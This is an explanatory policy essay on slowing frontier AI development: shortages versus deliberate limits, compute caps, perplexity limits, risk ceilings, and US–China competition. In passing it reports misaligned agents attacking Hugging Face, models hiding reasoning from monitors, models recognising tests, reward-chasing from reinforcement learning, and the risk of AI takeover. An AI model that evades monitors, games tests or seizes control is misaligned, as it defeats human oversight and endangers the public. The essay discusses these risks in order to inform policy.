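Some people suspect that the labs are calling for a slowdown because it would cut their costs. The motive is plausible, particularly if the slowdown would apply to every lab. For example, research and internal use take up most of Anthropic's compute. If all the labs cut back their research together, each could sell the spare compute to customers without falling behind the others.

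A lab that slowed down alone would save much less. It would still owe money on its contracts, and it could lose customers when a rival released a better model. Cost is therefore a poor explanation for OpenAI's pauses, which also required new spending on security and monitoring.

As Hsiao noted, no public evidence shows that cost motivated the calls, and the labs' orders suggest otherwise. A lab that wanted to save money would presumably buy less compute. But in September Anthropic still had infrastructure commitments of nearly $520 billion and showed no sign of changing its investment plans, according to the asset manager Invesco. OpenAI's spending plans had grown.

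Those orders also raise doubts about whether the labs expect to slow down at all. Invesco was skeptical and thought any pause might last only a few weeks. It also expected growing use of existing models to keep demand for compute rising, so a lab that intended to slow its research would still have reason to keep buying chips. The orders are therefore evidence against the cost-saving theory, but they can't show whether the labs are sincere about slowing down.

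### A shortage, a downturn and a decision compared

If nobody decides on a speed, a shortage of chips or a fall in investment may still slow the labs. The table compares them with a deliberate decision:

| | Shortage | Market downturn | Deliberate decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it come when risk is high? | Only by chance | Probably not | It can, if someone notices the danger in time |
| What does it slow? | Customers' use first, research later | Both, in an order that is hard to predict | Research, if that is its target |
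| Does delayed capacity arrive all at once? | Possibly, around 2028 | Less likely, because companies cancel projects | Yes, unless the limit rises gradually |
| Who pays? | Customers and small buyers | Shareholders, lenders and workers | The labs, their investors and people who would have benefited |
| Can anyone adjust it? | Only over years | Not reliably | Yes, within days |

Timing is the biggest weakness of both alternatives. The supply of chips in 2026 depends on factories that companies decided to build years earlier, and it did not change when Astra became able to break into well-protected systems. Downturns may even tend to come at the wrong time, because investors withdraw when AI disappoints them, as they did in December after OpenAI's revenue stalled, and pay more when models improve quickly. Money is therefore likely to be most plentiful when new abilities are appearing fastest.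 A frightening accident could drive investors away despite rapid progress, but Anthropic completed the largest share offering in history less than four months after the attack on Hugging Face.

A shortage also slows service to customers before it slows research, which is the wrong order if the aim is to slow frontier development. Anthropic rationed customers' access in early 2026 while its research grew rapidly, and the leading labs' research will suffer only when they can no longer outbid other buyers for chips. A downturn could slow either activity first, depending on whether a lab still had customers waiting for service. A deliberate limit can target research without restricting anyone else.

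Another problem is that a slowdown caused by a shortage is temporary, because high prices encourage chipmakers to build more capacity. Much of the new capacity will open in 2028, though analysts disagree about whether it will exceed demand. A slowdown caused by a downturn leaves less capacity available when it ends, because companies abandon factories and data centers.

A deliberate limit on training can create the largest jump. Suppose a lab's compute grows 2.6-fold a year, but a rule freezes the size of its training runs for two years. When the rule ends, its next run could use nearly seven times as much compute as the last one. The lab would have to deal with two years' worth of new abilities at once. Raising the limit gradually would avoid this. If the limit quadrupled each year after the freeze, it would take about four and a half years to catch up with the lab's compute.

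A shortage mostly hurts people who had no part in creating the risk, such as start-ups, university researchers and customers who can't get enough service. Memory makers earn record profits from it. In a downturn, investors bear the first losses, but Invesco warns that stock markets now depend so heavily on AI companies that a crash could also hurt the wider economy, because people who lose wealth spend less. A lasting deliberate slowdown carries some of the same danger. It would remove one of the two main sources of demand for compute, the drive for better models, and could leave the industry with more data centers than it needs. It would also delay any treatments or inventions that better models would have made possible.

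A deliberate decision is by far the easiest to adjust. OpenAI could resume some jobs and not others, and it restarted its largest run when it thought it was ready. Nobody can adjust a shortage this way, because new factories take years to build. But a company that can lift its own limit in a day can also lift it for bad reasons, such as a rival's new release.

### Pacing for people who want speed

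Accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible, usually oppose pacing. In *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, the writer Venkatesh Rao (2026) argues that pacing serves their goal: "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI."

This could work in at least two ways. A lab that fixes its safeguards before a large training run is less likely to have to stop halfway, and an industry that avoids a disaster is less likely to provoke a ban. Sacks makes a point close to the second. He thinks pacing would give politicians time for a more intelligent debate than one about what he describes as Senator Bernie Sanders's demand to "shut it all down".

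OpenAI's experience gives the idea some support. The company paused in September because of things its agents had done over the summer, and a longer review in August might have found them and made the second pause unnecessary. But the argument assumes that a careful lab keeps its position. If a less careful rival overtakes it, the industry may move just as fast with that rival in the lead.

### How deliberate decisions fail

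A deliberate decision to slow down can come at a bad time too. If it comes too early, it delays useful products without making anyone safer. If it waits until a model shows a dangerous ability, the model already exists, and hackers could steal it. Slowing down is also worth little unless people use the extra time. The blog Noahpinion suggests using it to improve alignment and security at biology labs, but an AI company can't provide the lab security.

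The largest companies may also shape the rules to suit themselves. The economist George Stigler argued half a century ago that industries usually obtain the regulation they want. The New Indian Express cites his work in answer to Trump, who had asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. Sacks makes the accusation directly, saying that METR, one of the groups that might inspect the labs, is "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". He also objects to letting such groups police companies that aren't even at the frontier. Whether or not he is right about METR, safety rules can favor large companies without anyone intending it. OpenAI can afford isolated computers and teams that respond to an alarm within 30 minutes, but a small competitor might not be able to.

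Governments may also refuse to act. In September, Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was far ahead of China and meant to stay there.

A shortage is harder to evade than a rule, because nobody can train a model on chips that don't exist. A rule works only if someone can check that companies are following it. The New Indian Express writes that a data center training a new model looks exactly the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes. The newspaper compares the problem with the 1963 nuclear test ban, which covered tests in the air, in space and under water but allowed them underground, where other countries could not detect them from a distance. Limits on AI may likewise end up covering whatever inspectors can count, such as chips, even if the most dangerous progress comes from better methods.

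## How deliberate limits would work and what they would cost

In his September essay, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had improved much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The attack on Hugging Face had also shown how far a group of misaligned agents would go. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

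Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of that year were too weak to deceive anyone or carry out attacks, so researchers could not have studied those problems in them. Researchers can see what works and what goes wrong in today's models. He believes one or two extra years of research on them could greatly reduce the danger.

### Amodei's three steps

First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators the same access as its employees, so that the evaluators could check both its training methods and its finished models. Bank regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks for the same reason. The evaluators would also make it possible to check a promise to slow down, though they would not slow anyone down by themselves. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government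 help where the law makes this difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, supported the plan, and Altman said OpenAI would admit evaluators too, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the plan an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance.

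On September 29, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord. Each company promised internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and oversight by a board committee, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The companies will also meet regularly to set safety standards, but the accord does not address the speed of AI development. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarized its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Amodei's proposals for outside evaluators and common safety standards therefore have some official support, but his proposed limits on the rate of progress do not.

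### What Anthropic has done alone

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (November 30, 2026) proposed a law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, limit the speed of recursive self-improvement, and pace frontier AI development more generally. He also described what Anthropic had already done. Since mid-October, six METR researchers have had access to new Claude models similar to what employees have, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*. Anthropic has postponed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027, to improve the company's security and the model's alignment.

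Anthropic has also introduced a 14-day wait after it trains a model that advances the frontier. During that time, it will not use the model to make future models more capable, though it can use it for safety research. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. The effect depends on how often new models arrive. If a lab finishes a better model every 120 days, a 14-day wait keeps the newest one out of capabilities research about 12% of the time, and a 90-day wait does so 75% of the time. Staff and older models would continue that research during the wait.

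Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or can confirm when training starts. The company also decides for itself when its safeguards are good enough. But it probably did postpone something, because its October prospectus had already mentioned a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there would carry legal risk.

Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reported that Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18. A lab that delayed longer on its own would lose more of its lead, so most proposals try to apply the same limit to every lab.

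### Moving compute away from research

Larsen and Dean propose limiting the share of its compute that a lab can spend on capabilities R&D, meaning research and training that make models more capable. Outsiders would need to know how the lab uses its chips, so the plan starts with a system of disclosure:

1. The lab logs every job on its chips, including who ran it, how long it took, and which model and data it used.
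2. It converts different chips into a common unit, and AI classifiers and human reviewers then decide which jobs contributed to capabilities. Work that improves both capabilities and safety counts as capabilities R&D, and so do agents that help with it.
3. The lab regularly publishes the share of compute that went to each use, and an independent auditor checks the figures.

Larsen and Dean illustrate the change with an invented lab:

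| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities R&D | 64% | 19% |
| Customer traffic also used for training | 2% | 1% |
| Other service to customers | 19% | 51% |
| Monitors that watch for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Safety and other non-capabilities research | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Their main estimate assumes a stricter limit, a 15% cap from January 2027, which they think would delay an intelligence explosion by roughly a year. In their view, a year's delay probably wouldn't be enough to prevent AI from taking control, so governments should use the time to prepare a more lasting system.

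The cap reduces research compute once but lets it grow again afterward. If capabilities work falls from 66% of a lab's compute to 15%, its compute drops by more than three quarters. A lab whose total compute quadruples every year would return to the old amount in about 13 months, while one whose total grows 2.6-fold a year would take about 19 months. The cap's effect therefore lasts longer in a chip shortage and fades sooner in a glut.

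The hardest part is deciding what counts as safety research, because much of it also makes models more useful. AI Futures Project, where Larsen and Dean work, earlier proposed requiring labs to use at least 70% of their compute to serve customers and 25% for safety research, and to publish the results and most of the code from that research. A lab that used the 25% to improve its models would then be giving its discoveries to competitors. But it might also keep its best secret methods out of the safety experiments, which would make the experiments less relevant to its real models.

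A cap on shares would probably gain most of its extra time early, when models are less dangerous but also less helpful with safety research. Another of AI Futures Project's options would let labs use AI for research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. This rule would slow progress more at higher levels of capability, because it would restrict labs most if AI were speeding up research rapidly and hardly at all if it weren't.

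### Limits on how capable models can be

OpenAI's leaders prefer to limit the models themselves. Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, which labs could raise as their safeguards improved. OpenAI says a lab would have to show that it could still monitor its models before passing the first limit.

A limit needs a measure, and OpenAI's is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. During pre-training, a model learns to give a probability to each possible next token. Researchers then test it on text it hasn't seen:

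log-perplexity = −average of ln(probability given to the actual next token)

Suppose a model gives the correct token a probability of 50% in one case and 12.5% in another. Its log-perplexity is (0.69 + 2.08) ÷ 2, or about 1.39, and its perplexity is e^1.39, or 4. On average, it is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens, so a lower perplexity is better.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that nearly all the abilities of modern AI come from this kind of prediction, and that later training mostly brings them out. On OpenAI's main test, GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. The Free Press Journal reported that the model that began answering long-standing questions in mathematics was at about 0.76. Pachocki expects more abilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68 but doesn't know what they will be.

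A perplexity limit would apply however a lab improved its model, whereas a compute cap would not stop a lab from building a far stronger model without using more chips. A lab could do that if AI finds much more efficient ways to train, and Pachocki thinks a burst of such discoveries could come as soon as 2027.

But it would miss improvements made after pre-training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied with Anthropic's own figures. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on the reply, gives these scores for OpenAI's models on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

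| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was much more capable. The 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 equals more than a year of frontier progress, although perplexity hardly changed between the two models.

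Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much progress would continue under such a limit. It compares 19 freely available reasoning models released over 18 months. Among models with the same perplexity, scores on the index rose by 6.9 points a year, while the best models overall gained 13.3. If closed models behave the same way, a strict limit could at most halve the speed of progress. The slowdown might be smaller, because labs that could no longer improve pre-training would put more effort into other ways of improving their models.

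Kaplan worries about that shift too. Labs would rely more on reinforcement learning, in which a badly designed task can teach a model to chase a high score instead of doing what people want. In Anthropic's tests, its larger pre-trained models had slightly lower misalignment scores than its smaller ones. A perplexity limit might therefore encourage the riskier kind of training. The evidence is weak, though, because Anthropic's newer models are better at recognizing tests.

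Labs could also raise a model's perplexity to make it look less capable than it is. Ivanov points out that a model that never writes the letter Z would have infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable. Even honest labs train and test on different data, which is one of the weaknesses Pachocki acknowledges, according to Mint's *Explained*.

Kaplan would combine measures including benchmarks of finished models, tests of whether they can evade monitoring, outside auditors and a waiting period before a new model helps build its successor. He accepts part of OpenAI's argument because stronger pre-trained models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down where monitors could read it. Perplexity is probably most useful as an early warning of that problem, but it would leave too much out if it were the only limit.

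### A ceiling on risk

Regulators care about danger, and compute and perplexity are proxies for it. AI Futures Project's most ambitious option would limit danger directly. Outside assessors would estimate each company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and the government would require that chance to stay below a threshold such as 1% a month. Three companies at that level for 18 months would create a combined risk of about 42%. By comparison, American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. The proposed threshold is so high because AI Futures Project puts the risk at 75% if development continues at full speed.

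In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) asks whether a government can promise both to keep the monthly risk low and to limit the delay, so that a rival doesn't catch up. His model covers the period from when AI can fully automate software engineering to when it beats top human experts at almost everything, which would last 18 months at full speed. A lab uses 45% of its compute to serve customers, 50% for capabilities research and 5% for safety research. Its total compute quadruples every year, and research speed rises with the square root of research compute.

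Monthly risks add up to a total, H, and the chance of catastrophe is:

probability = 1 − e^(−H)

A risk of 1% a month for a year gives H = 0.12, or a probability of about 11%. Safety research reduces the risk from every later model. Without it, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so safety research must halve the risk 5.8 times. Gan assumes that each halving takes 2.9 months if the lab spends all its compute on safety research, which makes about 17 months in total. The government allows a delay of 12 months, which gives the lab 30 months. If safety research were less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes (17 ÷ 30), no policy could meet both the risk ceiling and the limit on delay.

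His main solution is for the lab to put all its compute into safety research first, then repeat the development it would have done at full speed. After a year's delay, the lab would have four times as much compute, so it could match its original research with one-eighth of the total instead of half, and use much of the rest for safety.

If safety research is only just productive enough for this plan to keep both promises, the plan reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 8%. Customers lose all service for the first two years and 13% of its value over five years. If the government could be confident that safety research was as productive as Gan assumes, a delay of 7.5 months would be enough, and customers would lose only 4.1% of the service's value over five years. Better evidence about safety research would therefore save a lot of time and money.

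The plan depends on compute continuing to grow during the delay. A lab that waited a year would need 12.5% of its compute to repeat the original research if compute grew fourfold, but 19% if it grew 2.6-fold, which would leave less for safety. Slower compute growth helps a cap on research last longer, but it also makes waiting less productive.

Many of Gan's inputs are AI Futures Project's judgments, and nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the risk. The 8% figure is therefore much less reliable than the trade-off behind it. Larsen and Dean's cap would cause a fairly predictable delay, but how much safety it would provide is unknown. A risk ceiling would set the level of safety instead, but the delay could be any length, and assessors would have to measure a danger on which experts disagree widely.

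### How scarcity changes the price

A lab that limits research can use the freed chips for something else. The cost of the limit is therefore the value of the lost research minus what those chips earn, and a compute shortage raises those earnings.

Suppose a lab moves $10 billion worth of compute a year from research to customers. During a shortage, each dollar's worth brings in $3, less than half of Anthropic's average in early 2026. When supply matches demand, it brings in $1. In a glut, half of the freed chips stand idle and the others bring in 60 cents on the dollar. The research would have been worth $40 billion to the lab if it gave it up alone. It would be worth only $20 billion if every lab did the same, because part of its value lies in staying ahead of rivals:

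| Market for compute | Income from freed compute | Net cost if one lab slows down | Net cost to each lab if all slow down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortage | $30 billion | $10 billion | −$10 billion (a gain) |
| Balance | $10 billion | $30 billion | $10 billion |
| Glut | $3 billion | $37 billion | $17 billion |

The amounts are invented, but they fit what Anthropic did in early 2026, when it protected its research while limiting its customers. It must have valued that research more than the income it gave up. A shortage makes pacing cheaper for a single lab, but not free. With a shared limit, each lab might even be better off.

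That gain would shrink if the labs released too much compute at once. In Larsen and Dean's example, compute for customers rises about 2.7-fold. On Epoch AI's trends, the ratio of token demand to capacity grows about 2.9-fold a year, so customers could absorb the increase in about 11 months. If demand is growing more slowly than Epoch AI's rough figures suggest, prices would fall sooner.

Chips will probably be scarce throughout 2027 and may be plentiful in 2028, so labs would give up less by agreeing to a limit in 2027. In a glut, they would have more reason to abandon the limit, and physical supply would no longer restrain them. A voluntary agreement that works during the shortage may therefore need the force of law to survive afterward. However, a glut would let labs give idle chips to safety research while sacrificing little other work.

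### The law and Congress

Competitors who agree to hold back their products risk breaking antitrust law. The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on September 18, 2026, alleging that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver so that labs could discuss safety, while Altman thought safety work didn't need to wait for one. Pachocki's plan may carry less legal risk because each lab would adopt the limits individually, but the subscribers' suit is based on public statements rather than a signed contract. A government rule would avoid the problem because the labs would be obeying the law instead of agreeing with one another.

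By early December, members of Congress had put forward three main proposals, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) by Transformer, a publication on AI policy. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. Only the SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Even if Congress passed it in early 2027, they would not begin until the second half of 2028, after the period when slowing AI development would require the least sacrifice had probably ended.

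Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027 and have shown more interest in regulating AI, according to Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, but Trump can veto their bills. Even people who want regulation disagree about the details. Mowshowitz notes with approval that Amodei insists a federal law should let states go further and should not protect companies from lawsuits. Opponents such as Brivael Le Pogam, the co-founder of an AI video company, fear that large labs would write the rules to exclude smaller ones. Le Pogam adds that Amodei has no plan for keeping regulators honest.

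### Whether China would take the lead

The main objection to an American slowdown is that Chinese labs would continue and overtake American ones. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, written for the research organization Forethought, Parrack (2026) argues that the United States can slow down without being overtaken because it has about nine times as much AI compute as China. The US lead is several years in compute but only a few months in research.

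Parrack estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much compute as a Chinese counterpart. Because adding chips and AI researchers brings diminishing returns, this would make its research only about 1.9 times as fast, close to the square root of 3.5. The American lab could match the Chinese lab's speed with about 29% of its current research compute (1 ÷ 3.5) and use the rest for safety or customers.

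By the same reasoning, Larsen and Dean's 15% cap goes slightly too far. It would leave the American lab with about 23% of the compute it previously used for capabilities work. That is 0.8 times as much as the Chinese lab would have, if both had originally divided their compute the same way. The American lab's research would be about 11% slower than the Chinese lab's. Over a year, the United States would lose between one and two months of its lead, which looks acceptable if Chinese labs don't also copy or steal American work.

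Parrack considers three objections:

- China might combine its labs' compute in a single project while American companies kept theirs separate. This would change the comparison a great deal. If China has at most a tenth of the world's AI compute, its combined total would be close to what OpenAI alone had at the end of 2025, so a single American lab would have no advantage in compute to give up.
- Export controls might fail during the slowdown. China's compute would then grow while American labs were holding back, and the room for pacing would shrink. A limit that adjusted to China's estimated compute would be safer than one with a fixed share.
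- The United States might lose its lead by accident. It could respond by moving compute back into research, but only if it noticed in time. Labs sometimes keep their best models secret for months, so a warning based on public releases could come late.

Chinese labs depend partly on American progress to keep up, according to ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology. They are about six to seven months behind, measured by public releases, and perhaps two months more if you count models that American labs have not released. They stay that close partly by training on the outputs of American models, reusing methods that American labs have already proven, and buying specialized training data after its price has fallen. ChinaTalk compares this to a cyclist saving energy by riding behind the leader.

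Without training on the outputs of American models, Chinese labs would be about 13 to 14 months behind. This estimate comes mainly from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, which calculated that a 16-fold advantage in compute should give the top American labs a lead of about 13 months. It estimates that training on American outputs closes about half of that gap. The 16-fold figure compares the top labs of each country as groups, while Parrack's figure of 3.5 compares two individual labs, so the two figures imply very different amounts of room for a slowdown.

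If American labs slowed down, the Chinese labs would have fewer new models and methods to copy. To see how much this matters, suppose that the United States halves its pace, that Chinese labs' own efforts advance at the old American pace, and that copying always recovers half of the remaining gap. The table measures progress in months at full American speed:

| | American frontier | Chinese labs without copying | Chinese labs with copying | American lead |
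|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | −13 | −6.5 | 6.5 months |
| After 1 year | 6 | −1 | 2.5 | 3.5 months |
| After 2 years | 12 | 11 | 11.5 | 0.5 months |

If Chinese labs instead kept their full speed no matter how little there was to copy, the lead would fall to half a month after one year. This example supports ChinaTalk's view that restrictions on research would shrink the American lead without eliminating it, but only for about a year or two. A long slowdown would require China's agreement or tighter limits on its chips.

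Better protection against copying would allow a longer slowdown. Anthropic's early evidence suggests that new defenses have reduced the data that Chinese labs can extract by 90% to 99%. If the defenses held and the lead grew to 13 months, a year at half speed would still leave a lead of seven months. But even Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around the defenses. Coding, the skill that matters most for automated research, is especially hard to protect because customers can see what an agent does even when its reasoning is hidden.

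Another option is to continue research at full speed but release new models later. If American labs waited six more months, Chinese labs would lose about six months of new models to learn from, so the real gap between them might stay the same or widen. The delay would also give outsiders more time for testing. But it would not reduce the danger Amodei emphasizes most, because the labs could still use unreleased models to build better ones.

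### Export controls

US export controls restrict chipmaking equipment as well as advanced chips, deliberately creating a shortage for Chinese labs. They matter for pacing because the United States can slow down more safely when China can't advance by buying that hardware. Amodei supports three more bills, MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. Anthropic attributes the democracies' lead in compute partly to the existing controls, but it also benefits when the controls hold back its Chinese competitors.

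Chinese labs can get around export controls by renting compute abroad or smuggling chips. The Institute for Progress found a 16-fold difference in compute even after counting what Chinese labs rent abroad, so closing off foreign data centers could widen the difference further, while smuggling narrows it. Like any shortage, export controls also act slowly, because a Chinese lab can keep using its existing chips for years. Tighter rules in 2027 would have much of their effect in 2028 and 2029.

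The global chip shortage makes export controls cheaper for the United States. While memory and advanced processors are sold out, Nvidia can sell the chips it can't send to China to other buyers, often American ones. In a glut, the same rule would cost Nvidia sales, and chipmakers would have more reason to lobby against it. The controls would then be under the most pressure at about the time when American labs would also lose the most by keeping to their own limits.

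Export controls may also make Amodei's third step harder, since he wants the United States to seek China's cooperation on safety while denying it chips. The Global Times treated his whole plan as part of an effort to contain China. But the two aims seem at least partly compatible, since Washington took steps in September to set up a hotline with Beijing for reporting AI incidents while its export controls were still in force.
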